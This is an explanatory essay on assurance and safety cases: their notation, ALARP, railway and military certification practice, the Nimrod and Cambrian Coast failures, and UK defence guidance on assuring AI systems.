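# Assurance cases for AI systems used inside institutions

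## What is an assurance case?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property, such as safety, security or availability, in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case, and its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases back about six decades in industries such as nuclear power and defence. Researchers and developers have recently begun to write them for AI systems too.

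The most quoted definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023). It requires a contractor's structured argument and evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe for a given application" and a given environment. A safety case can therefore cover a machine only as used for a certain job in a certain place. The Ministry's definition of a system can include staff and procedures as well as equipment. An AI model inside a railway or a hospital is usually one part of such a system, along with the people who act on its output and the institution's rules that limit what those people may do.

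### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the brakes stop the train within 900 metres on dry rail". "The brakes are state of the art" barely qualifies, because it is too vague to be clearly true or false. Evidence is the facts a claim is based on, such as test results, inspection records or design analyses. The argument is the reasoning meant to show that the evidence supports the claim.

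For a long time, the argument was usually missing. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. They set 71 objectives for the most critical software but include no explicit explanation of why meeting those objectives makes the software good enough. Committee members presumably had reasons, and an assurance case would put those reasons in writing so that readers could challenge them.

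A real system needs a hierarchy of claims. The top claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on narrower ones, down to claims that rest directly on evidence. No one can test every path through a program of even moderate size, or foresee everything that will happen in the system's environment, so the argument can at most strongly support its conclusion, not prove it. Logicians call such reasoning inductive.

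### An example: finding defects in railway track

In a hypothetical example, a rail operator uses cameras on an inspection train to photograph the rails, and an image model built by a supplier flags the photographs that seem to show a defect. Inspectors confirm or dismiss each flag. Maintenance rules then determine when the line closes, based on the type and size of the confirmed defect. The operator is the deploying institution, meaning that it puts the system to use and is responsible for the result. Only the operator controls the inspectors and the rules.

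The operator's top claim is that inspecting the line this way keeps the risk of derailment from a broken rail acceptably low. Under it stand three sub-claims, each with one piece of evidence:

- The model flags nearly all the defects in the photographs it receives. In a test on 500 photographs of known defects, it flagged 490.
- Inspectors confirm nearly all the real defects among the flags. In a trial on flagged defects that engineers had already measured at the trackside, inspectors confirmed 95%.
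- The rules close the line before a confirmed defect can break the rail. An engineering analysis compares the speed at which cracks grow with the deadlines in the rules.

The argument covers each stage in handling a defect, from photograph to closure. If every stage works, few dangerous defects stay in the track. On these made-up figures, the first two stages together catch 98% × 95%, or about 93%, of defects on one inspection run. The operator would have to argue separately that missing seven defects in a hundred is acceptable.

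A worse problem is that some cracks start inside the rail, where a camera cannot see them. The argument depends on the unstated assumption that every dangerous defect shows in a photograph. If a fifth of dangerous defects are internal, the system catches only 80% × 93%, or about 74%, of them all and leaves roughly a quarter in the track. This can happen even though all three sub-claims are true and every test was done correctly. A bigger test of the same kind would not reveal the gap, because an internally cracked rail looks sound in a photograph.

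Once the assumption is written down, the operator could look for evidence that internal cracks are rare on this line, add ultrasonic inspection with a fourth sub-claim to cover it, or narrow the top claim to surface defects. Narrowing the claim fixes the logic, but internal cracks then need a separate argument. Rushby gives a similar example from aviation, in which an engineer argues that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The argument holds only if the component has no other mode. Reviewers call a reason to doubt an argument, such as a possible fourth mode, a defeater.

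### Two ways of drawing the argument

Many authors write assurance cases in plain prose. For larger arguments, engineers tend to use a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The current definition is in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. GSN has six main elements.

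| Element | What it holds | In the track example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, as a full sentence | The model flags nearly all the defects in the photographs it receives |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Follow a defect from photograph to closure |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Results of the 500-photograph test |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope or the terms of a claim | The named line, the type of camera, the current closure rules |
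| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Every dangerous defect shows on the surface of the rail |
| Justification | The author's reason for a claim or a strategy | The operator closes track only after these stages, so they cover the whole process |

Despite its name, a "solution" is a reference to a test report or an analysis. Two kinds of arrow join the elements. SupportedBy runs from a goal down to whatever supports it, and InContextOf links a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so a goal can never end up supporting itself. An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the point where it is attached, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. In the track example, an assumption about surface defects attached to the top goal would apply to every test result below it.

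The other common notation is Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard. Its three terms correspond roughly to GSN's goal, strategy and solution. Rushby finds the two notations very similar, apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. They differ more in emphasis. CAE users tend to explain at length why each step holds, while GSN users rely more on the diagram to convey the argument. Rushby also complained that both notations left some meanings imprecise, so two readers could interpret the same diagram differently, though the 2021 standard does specify which parts of an argument an assumption applies to. A well-drawn diagram in any notation can still contain a bad argument, and SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

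### Hazard, risk and "acceptably safe"

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase, which is a hazard because someone could slip on it. The risk depends on how likely a fall is and how serious the injury would be. A cracked rail is also a hazard. The risk depends on how likely it is to break under a train before anyone acts, and on what would then happen to the passengers.

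The Ministry of Defence defines safety as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system can still carry some risk. Its standard follows the usual British scheme, which sorts risks into three groups. Some risks are intolerable, and the organisation must reduce them whatever the cost. Others are so small that following up-to-date standards and good practice is enough. Risks between these two levels are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

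The Court of Appeal interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). It held that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

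A measure that costs somewhat more than it saves fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP the organisation may still have to adopt it. The larger the risk, the further the cost can exceed the benefit before the organisation may reject the measure, though no formula sets that limit. ALARP does not require every conceivable precaution or guarantee that nobody will get hurt.

Inspectors usually avoid the arithmetic by comparing what an organisation does with recognised good practice. With a new technology, there may be no such practice to compare with. HSE then expects the organisation to follow whatever good practice does apply and to weigh the remaining risk directly against the cost of reducing it. The track operator could well be in this position when deciding whether a person should also check a sample, or all, of the photographs that the model did not flag. That decision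 depends on how many defects the extra work would find and what it would cost, and the operator would need to produce those figures itself.

All of these judgements hold only for an operating context, meaning the tasks, users, inputs, surroundings and rules that the claim covers. The operator's figures might come from daylight photographs of one main line, with trained inspectors and the present closure rules. If the operator moves the model to a wet tunnel or gives its flags to untrained staff, the test results are still accurate for the original conditions but no longer support the claim.

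### Who has to make the argument

Whether an operator must write any of this down depends on the type of regulation. Prescriptive regulation specifies the precautions an operator must take. For example, after 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in 1862, when a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft, British law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Goal-based regulation specifies the result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule would require a one-metre rail along the edge, while a goal-based rule would require the operator to keep people from falling off. The operator would then have to show that its chosen method does so.

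One problem with purely prescriptive rules is that an operator that has put up a required guard rail has done its legal duty, so if somebody falls anyway, the fault seems to lie with whoever wrote the rule. Rules are also based on past experience, so they fit new technology badly and can even stop an operator from adopting better practice. For example, if a rule required an inspector to walk every mile of track each week, an operator that used cameras instead would be breaking it even if the cameras found twice as many defects.

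Goal-based regulation has drawbacks too, mainly for the regulator, who must judge a new argument each time. Penny and colleagues, who worked on rules for air traffic software, wanted regulators to set bounds on what counts as an acceptable argument and to demand more rigour as the risk rises. Rushby worried that a one-off safety case may be read closely only by its writers and one regulator, whereas a whole industry examines a published standard, and therefore recommended building most cases from templates that the wider community had already scrutinised.

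In practice, regulators mix goals-based and rules-based regulation. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* reports that a pure version of either is rare. The Office of Rail and Road, which regulates safety on Britain's railways, describes changes in railway law since 2005 as part of a general move from rules to goal-setting. It is hard to establish whether this move improves safety. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for an empirical basis for preferring one approach and reached no definitive conclusion.

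### From Windscale to Grenfell

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues date their adoption to 1965, while Rushby dates the practice to the late 1950s and treats 1965 as the year legislation made it compulsory. Those early cases were narratives about a plant's design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered an American reactor type that relied on computers for emergency shutdown and other functions, and the engineers found that they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They responded by requiring an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. The argument was often still hard to find, and in 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract it from the prose.

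Outside the nuclear industry, the turning point came in 1972, when a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks should control them and that regulations should set goals. Offshore oil kept an older system of permits until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases, the industry adopted them, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. Other things also changed offshore after the disaster, so this figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but they report critics' complaint that robust evidence that it works is lacking. They also acknowledge that it can become mere paperwork, as the review of a lost RAF Nimrod aircraft found.

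Rail, like offshore oil, adopted safety cases after disasters: the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. The newest field is housing, where high-rise residential buildings in Britain now need safety cases after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people.

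## How do rail and defence certification use assurance cases?

New railway signals and military aircraft need approval before they enter service, and the people who approve them rely on a safety case. A railway safety case is usually several documents written by different companies, and European standards specify how they fit together. In British military aviation, one named person owns a single argument that covers the aircraft, its crew and its maintenance.

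### What a railway safety case contains

EN 50129 is the European standard for the safety approval of electronic signalling. Two companion standards deal with the management of safety over a system's life (EN 50126) and with software development (EN 50128). The supplier normally writes the safety case, which has six parts:

- The definition of the system fixes its version, its boundary and its connections to other equipment.
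- The quality management report gives evidence that the supplier controlled its work well enough to keep human error down.
- The safety management report covers the search for hazards, the safety requirements that came out of it and the supplier's checks on them.
- The technical safety report is the engineering argument. It explains how the system works when nothing is wrong, what happens when a part fails, and how the equipment copes with heat or electrical interference.
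- A section on related safety cases names the other cases on which this one depends.
- The conclusion states the claim and the limits within which it holds.

Much of a rail safety case concerns how the supplier worked, because testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For SIL 4 train control, the European specifications allow about one dangerous failure per billion hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years. Nobody can run a test for that long. The figure also covers only random failures, such as a component wearing out, and not software mistakes, which are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever certain inputs occur.

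*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes the development process in EN 50128. Developers turn the client's needs into requirements, the requirements into a design and the design into code, checking each stage against the one before. They then test the code against the same stages in reverse order. The client has to help write the first requirements so that it understands what it is buying and how to operate the system.

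### Three levels, and the conditions that link them

EN 50129 defines three levels of safety case. A generic product safety case covers one reusable item, whichever railway buys it. A generic application safety case covers a collection of products for one type of use. A specific application safety case covers a single installation, with one part for the design and one for the physical work.

The standard is for signalling, but I can illustrate its levels with the track-inspection system from the previous section. The supplier's case for its image model would be a generic product case. A case for the model together with a camera, an inspection train and a screen for the inspectors would be a generic application case. A case for that whole system on one named line would be a specific application case.

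This arrangement saves repeated work because a supplier with ten customers can make the product argument once, and each customer then argues only about its own railway. But the supplier doesn't control how its customers use the product, so its claim holds only under certain conditions, called application conditions. The technical safety report has to list them.

Suppose the supplier claims that its model flags nearly all visible defects, provided that the camera can resolve one millimetre, the train stays below 60 km/h and a trained inspector looks at every flag within 24 hours. The company that assembles the inspection train can meet the first condition by fitting a suitable camera, and records this in its own safety case. It doesn't control the drivers or inspectors, so it passes the other two conditions to the operator, perhaps with new ones. The operator turns the speed limit into an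 instruction to drivers and the 24-hour limit into a staff rota, and the specific application case then needs evidence that both work. If the operator can't staff the rota at weekends, the supplier's claim doesn't hold for flags raised then, and the operator needs another argument for them.

The conditions a supplier passes to an operator can be misunderstood or incomplete. An operator that receives a speed limit without the reason for it may relax the limit later, thinking it only reduces wear on the camera mounting. It is worse if the supplier never wrote the condition down. The argument in the previous section relied on the unstated assumption that every dangerous defect shows on the surface of the rail, so an operator could meet every condition on the supplier's list and still miss all the internal cracks.

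### What the operator and the assessor add

A supplier's safety case covers equipment, while the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment covers changes to the railway, including changes to procedures or to the organisation. The method is a 2013 EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Whoever proposes a change must first decide whether it affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. Significance depends on how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, how easily staff could monitor or reverse it, and the combined effect of earlier, smaller changes.

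For a significant change, the proposer defines the system and lists the hazards. It can show that each risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. The resulting safety requirements go into a hazard record, which names the organisation responsible for each. The proposer must then show that the finished system meets them. Comparison often takes the least work, but it is allowed only if the older system has proved acceptably safe in use and has similar functions and operating conditions.

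The operator's safety management system covers what happens after approval, through standing arrangements for training staff, controlling contractors, investigating incidents and auditing all of these. From 1994 to 2006, British train operators had to write a safety case for their whole business. Regulations made in 2006 instead required them to run a safety management system and hold a certificate from the regulator. In the track example, this system keeps the 24-hour condition true two years later, when half the inspectors have left.

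An independent assessor reviews the argument for people who may lack the time or knowledge to do so. On the Cambrian project described below, the assessor read the safety case documents first and graded its findings by seriousness. A panel of Network Rail's own experts then considered those findings and decided whether to accept the documents. The assessor can therefore stop a weak argument only if it asks the right question and keeps it open until somebody answers.

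### Who owns a military safety case

Defence Standard 00-056 requires the contractor to produce a safety case for a product. The contractor knows the equipment but usually doesn't know who will fly it, how often or in what weather. British military air regulation therefore requires a wider safety argument, owned by someone other than the contractor.

The Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry of Defence set up after the Nimrod disaster, requires in *RA 1205* that each safety case have exactly one owner at any time. While the Ministry is buying an aircraft, the owner is the Senior Responsible Owner, who is accountable for the whole purchasing programme. Before service flying puts anyone's life at risk, ownership passes to an Operating Duty Holder, a commander personally accountable for that risk. If two organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each needs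 its own safety case.

The owner has to show both that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its crews and maintainers operate it safely. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* uses aircrew competence as an example. A training unit could never support the claim that "all aircrew are qualified", because some of its crew are there to learn, so the manual recommends claiming that everybody is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor. For people trained elsewhere, the owner also needs evidence that the outside school has a reliable way of reporting shortfalls in its training.

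The argument starts long before the aircraft flies and changes as the project goes on:

| Stage | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|
| Outline business case | The aircraft has the potential to be managed safely throughout its life |
| Full business case | Safety has influenced the choice and design of the aircraft |
| Test flying | The test flights themselves are safe enough, in a separate case that the organisation flying them owns |
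| Entry into service | Evidence supports the full argument for the intended use |
| Every year in service | The claims, arguments and evidence still hold |

After each annual review, the Duty Holder issues a personal statement that every risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Some events call for an earlier review, including an accident, a design change, a new use for the aircraft, a new safety device that the wider industry has adopted, and any proposal to change the retirement date. Independent assurance must take place before the aircraft enters service. Organisations that supply part of the argument must tell the owner about any deficiency that could affect it.

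Civil aviation has no such single owner. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part, which works because commercial flying has a stable and well-understood setting. Military aircraft do many different jobs, some of them inherently dangerous, so the regulator wants one person to cover the equipment, people and surroundings in a single argument.

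### The Nimrod safety case

The present military rules are largely a reaction to one accident. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could get as hot as 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system and that the crew could not reach.

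Work on the Nimrod's safety case began in 2001, a year before the Ministry of Defence made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, the Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the summary of the official inquiry reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The inquiry's findings, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, were that the work took nearly four years, up to March 2005, and cost over £400,000.

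Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fatal hazard was among those that nobody had properly closed or reduced, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). No operator or engineer at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the case, and very few knew that it existed. The Ministry's team signed it off during a slide presentation.

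Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fleet with a 1% chance of a catastrophic fire each year still has about a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. Conditions were also changing as the aircraft aged and the air force flew them harder in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were warnings, as was the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, when the safety case was still unfinished. People who assume an aircraft is safe tend to read such events as proof that it can survive them.

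The Ministry and QinetiQ could have caught the problem. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Human Factors 101's commentary on the inquiry, blames the Ministry for accepting the manufacturer's work with little review or challenge. It also quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that the Ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

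Haddon-Cave thought that the whole military system had slipped into "paper safety", in which producing documents took the place of reducing risk. He found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally:

- They were too long, sometimes in order to justify the invoice.
- The language was obscure.
- Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones.
- Cases for old aircraft were mostly trawls through decades of design records.
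- Project teams routinely outsourced the writing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft.
- Operators and maintainers contributed too little.
- The cost was out of proportion to the risk.
- Authors treated ageing aircraft as if they were still in their original condition.
- People wrote the cases to comply with a rule, and tended to give the answer the customer wanted.
- Auditors looked at the process and not at the content.
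- Authors set out to show that the aircraft was safe, and did not ask what could make it unsafe.
- The finished documents sat on shelves.

Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good. The engineer Nancy Leveson has since criticised safety cases more generally, saying that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look only for evidence that it is.

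Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", as a reminder to manage risk and not assume safety. He also wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff, and to keep them short and easy to understand. The Ministry accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but the current regulation still uses the name "safety case". It also makes the operator the owner, whereas Haddon-Cave had suggested the regulator. The Military Aviation Authority sensibly argues that owner and regulator should be separate because nobody should both write an argument and declare it acceptable.

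The new rules did not solve the problem quickly. The authority, which began work after the inquiry, reports in the same manual that safety cases were too often just collections of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim.

### The lost speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no lineside signals. They were Britain's pilot for a European system in which a computer at a control centre sends each train permission to move, along with a maximum speed, and the driver reads both on a screen in the cab. The system came fully into use in March 2011.

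Late on 19 October 2017, the computer restarted itself, as it did ten to twelve times a year when its software could not resolve a situation. The restart erased seven temporary speed restrictions, which were held in volatile memory. A second system, GEST, should have sent a new copy but did not. The signallers' screen nevertheless showed all seven restrictions in place, marked with green flags, so the signallers let trains run again.

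The next morning, four trains travelled over the line without the speed restrictions, which were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. One passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h before its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt, but if a walker can see 200 metres along the track, that increase in speed cuts the warning from 24 seconds to 9.

The designers at Ansaldo STS, the supplier, had foreseen that an upload might fail. European rules called for SIL 4 protection against excessive speed, and GEST met only SIL 2. To make up the difference, the designers relied on signallers to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list after every restart, before they released the trains. This check was in effect an application condition, and following it did not help because the screen was wrong.

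The check could add protection only if the screen got its information independently of the upload. But a single software thread in GEST handled both the upload and the screen's information. When it stopped, the upload failed and the screen kept showing the old data. Suppose, for illustration, that an upload fails after one restart in 1,000 and that the screen wrongly shows success one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they happen together after one restart in a million, or about once in 90,000 years at eleven restarts a year. If one fault causes both, they happen together after one restart in 1,000, or about once in 90 years.

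RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably stopped the thread, but could not confirm this because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while getting the trains running again.

This went unnoticed partly because nobody had written down the need for two separate data paths. Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements, colleagues in Spain wrote the software, and the Spanish team probably didn't know that the signallers' check depended on separation. The hazard analysis included a requirement that the screen always match the computer's data, but the test for it did not cover a failure of the software that supplied data to the screen.

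GEST also had no generic product safety case. Its safety argument relied on comparing it with the version for a French high-speed line. The supplier's safety report, which Network Rail countersigned, stated that the French version met its safety requirements and that the changes for Wales preserved this. It did not mention that the French system was still in development. Before the French system went into service, its engineers moved the speed restrictions into permanent memory so that a restart could no longer erase them, but the Welsh system kept the original design.

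The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, nearly found the gap. It raised a finding in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version, and it asked for one. Ansaldo STS replied that no product safety case existed because the French railway SNCF had not required one, and sent SNCF's review of the larger system instead. The assessor accepted this and closed its finding. If it had left the finding open, Network Rail's panel would have seen the departure from the standard more clearly and might have asked for more.

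Network Rail had limited experience of the technology. It hired specialists and set up expert review groups, but neither these groups nor the assessor had instructions to examine GEST's detailed requirements critically. Another body checked the system against European rules on compatibility between railways. GEST fell outside those rules, so that body did not have to look at it closely either.

RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the fault. Hitachi STS, which took over Ansaldo STS, told investigators that nobody could have written one, because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB did not accept the supplier's other documents as an adequate substitute. RAIB seems right to say only "probably", because the supplier's hazard analysis had considered wrong information on the screen but missed the shared thread, and the same people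 might have missed it again in a product safety case.

Immediately after the incident, the control centre had staff enter every restriction by hand after a restart and confirm it with a test train. RAIB also asked Hitachi STS for a technical fix that would make such procedures unnecessary. The rail regulator marked that recommendation as closed more than six years after the incident, in a letter titled *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024).

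### Arguments divided among several organisations

A review that relies on another review adds little new evidence, so in both cases the involvement of several competent organisations could have reassured a reader too much. On the Nimrod, the Ministry relied on the manufacturer, and the project also had an independent adviser. On the Cambrian lines, Network Rail relied partly on its assessor, which relied on SNCF's review. RAIB reminded assessors to find out how far an earlier review went before accepting its conclusions, since it may have had a different purpose.

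The cases differ in what a better reader could have found. Fuel pipes next to very hot ones are a visible hazard, and Nimrod maintainers might well have pointed it out if asked. Haddon-Cave's remedies, especially the role for front-line staff, fit that kind of failure, but they would have done less for the Cambrian lines. Signallers there were already part of the argument, and they could not have learned from control-room experience that one software thread fed both the upload and their screen. Only the supplier could have known that, and it had not noticed.

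Bringing an assurance argument in-house solves only part of the problem. A single owner can see that a question has no answer, but still needs the supplier's detailed knowledge and enough skill to challenge it. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, similarly advised organisations to remain an "intelligent customer" and not to outsource their thinking. Network Rail tried to buy in the skill it lacked, but did not instruct those experts to look where the fault was.

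Division can work, as civil aviation shows, but it becomes riskier when a product moves to a new setting or its use changes and the safety argument isn't updated to match. The air force flew the Nimrod harder and for longer than its designers had planned. GEST had different users in Wales than in France. Track maintenance staff entered the speed restrictions on the French line, while signallers entered them on the Cambrian lines, and the signallers' check became part of the safety argument.

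Requiring every contributor to report changes that could affect someone else's argument, as the military rules now do for deficiencies, might not have been a sufficient safeguard on the Cambrian lines. The French engineers moved the restrictions into permanent memory so that maintenance staff would not have to check them after every restart. They removed the danger by accident, so they would have reported the change as a convenience for staff, without mentioning the fault.

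## What do rail and defence authorities now ask of AI?

British rail and defence authorities expect anyone who wants to use AI to argue for its safety through the same safety cases and safety management systems as for other equipment. They have no separate certification scheme for AI. Defence officials have explained in some detail what the safety argument should cover, but as of May 2026 the rail regulator had mostly promised guidance.

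### Fixed models and conventional limits

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) gives the most specific technical advice. This short notice covers AI that could affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The authority regards AI as one more way of building a system, so the applicant needs as much evidence as for any other technology performing the same function. It accepts that AI differs from ordinary software, especially in its detailed requirements and how engineers verify them, and that the resulting risks can be hard to quantify.

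It still calls for the system safety case to include those risks and the uncertainty in any estimate of them. Suppose an applicant estimates one dangerous error per 100,000 flying hours, but the evidence is compatible with anything from one per 20,000 to one per million. The commander who has to accept the risk needs the whole range, because the true rate could be five times the estimate.

For early uses, the authority recommends training a model on large, high-quality datasets and then leaving it fixed, so that the version in the aircraft is the one engineers tested. It also recommends designs that depend less on the AI, for example by adding safety monitors built with traditional methods. A conventional program might reject any command from the model that would bank the aircraft too steeply.

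Adaptive systems use feedback to change their own behaviour while in service. The authority does not ban them, but until engineers better understand how to assure them, it expects "significant certification challenges" for those that perform safety functions. For uncrewed aircraft that don't need full certification, it suggests compensating for a weaker assurance argument with manual overrides, kill switches or limits on the aircraft's use.

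An applicant for a certified aircraft should propose its approach in a formal document called a Military Certification Review Item and get the authority's agreement. The authority lists guidance that may help, including a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning and an industry standard that was still in development. If no standard fits, the applicant has to argue from the general principles of the safety case, using trials, analysis and in-service monitoring.

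The authority wants that monitoring to look for evidence that the system is not safe. This partly answers Haddon-Cave's complaint that authors set out only to prove safety. The authority also says that nobody can test AI in all foreseeable conditions, and that testing can't replace careful development. Applicants should therefore plan for the possibility that the AI will sometimes behave anomalously.

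### At least as safe as what it replaces

AI often takes over a job that people or older software already do. In these cases, the authority suggests that the applicant may be able to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE). The Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, contains the same test. In its example, if AI plans routes that people used to plan, the risk of failure should be no greater than when people did it.

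The applicant must first consider whether the old performance target is still acceptable. Without that step, a poor existing system would justify an equally poor replacement. The Nimrod's 30 years of service, for example, might have looked like a respectable standard to match.

Neither document defines "globally". It probably means that the AI may do worse in some situations if it does better in others, as long as the total risk is no higher. That total has to measure risk, not just count errors. Suppose that 90 of every 100 track defects are in plain rail and 10 are at welds. Human inspectors miss 10% of each kind, or 10 defects in all. A model misses 2% of the defects in plain rail but 30% of those at welds, or about 5 in all, half as many as the inspectors. But if a missed weld defect is ten times as likely to derail a train as a missed defect in plain rail, the model's total risk is about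 two-thirds higher than the inspectors'.

The comparison also takes a lot of data when the existing method is good. If people make a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases, an operator needs about 3,000 representative test cases in which the model makes no such error to be 95% confident that it is no worse. If the model makes one such error, the operator needs about 4,700. An operator that has never measured how often its inspectors miss defects has no figure to compare with the model's.

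### What JSP 936 requires

JSP 936 applies to AI in weapons, intelligence analysis and logistics, and to large language models in personnel work, but not to low-risk use of common office tools. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. In a cover note, the MOD says the directive is in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply.

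Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send an annual statement of assurance, with auditable evidence, to one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants. When AI passes from one organisation to another, such as from developers to an operational command, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

Who must approve an AI system depends on its ethical risk, which includes the risk of physical harm. The organisation itself can approve minor and moderate risks, a defence-wide committee considers major ones, and the most serious go to that senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating reflects the risk that would remain if all the planned safeguards worked as intended. This seems a weak point, because a team that overestimates its safeguards also gets them reviewed at a lower level. The designers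 of the Cambrian signalling system would have counted the signallers' check as a working safeguard.

After approval, staff must monitor the AI's performance and its surroundings to confirm that it is still working within the operating context that the original evidence covers. If they update the model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones. For example, retraining the track-inspection model on photographs from tunnels might improve its results there but make it worse in daylight, and a test on tunnel photographs alone would not reveal this. If they substantially change the computer that runs the model, they must show again that it works. If a system in use goes outside acceptable bounds, its operators must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

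AI from an outside supplier must meet the same standard as AI that the Ministry builds. The Ministry must also have assurance of where all the training and test data came from, but a team that buys a general-purpose language model trained on much of the internet is unlikely to get a full account of that data. The directive allows exceptions if the team assesses and manages the added risk, so much may depend on how readily officials grant them. It also states that the difficulty of assuring AI will make it too risky for some applications, and that defence must not use it there.

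### Progress in applying the directive

The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first year of work by the responsible AI officers. By then, 17 organisations had appointed them. The report describes responsible AI in the Ministry as being at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had built the directive into their existing assurance processes. A minority reported not yet using AI.

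In their statements, the officers all identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge. They can't fill this gap themselves, because their job is to make sure their organisations have the right processes, not to test or certify systems. Somebody else has to judge whether the evidence for each system is good enough. The MOD also reported inconsistent contract terms and variable suppliers. It warned of duplicated work where organisations lack the maturity to be "intelligent customers", the phrase Haddon-Cave had used after the Nimrod inquiry.

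The Ministry is reporting on its own progress here, and it does not say how many systems passed or failed assurance. Its report is therefore better evidence of what is missing than of whether the directive makes AI safer.

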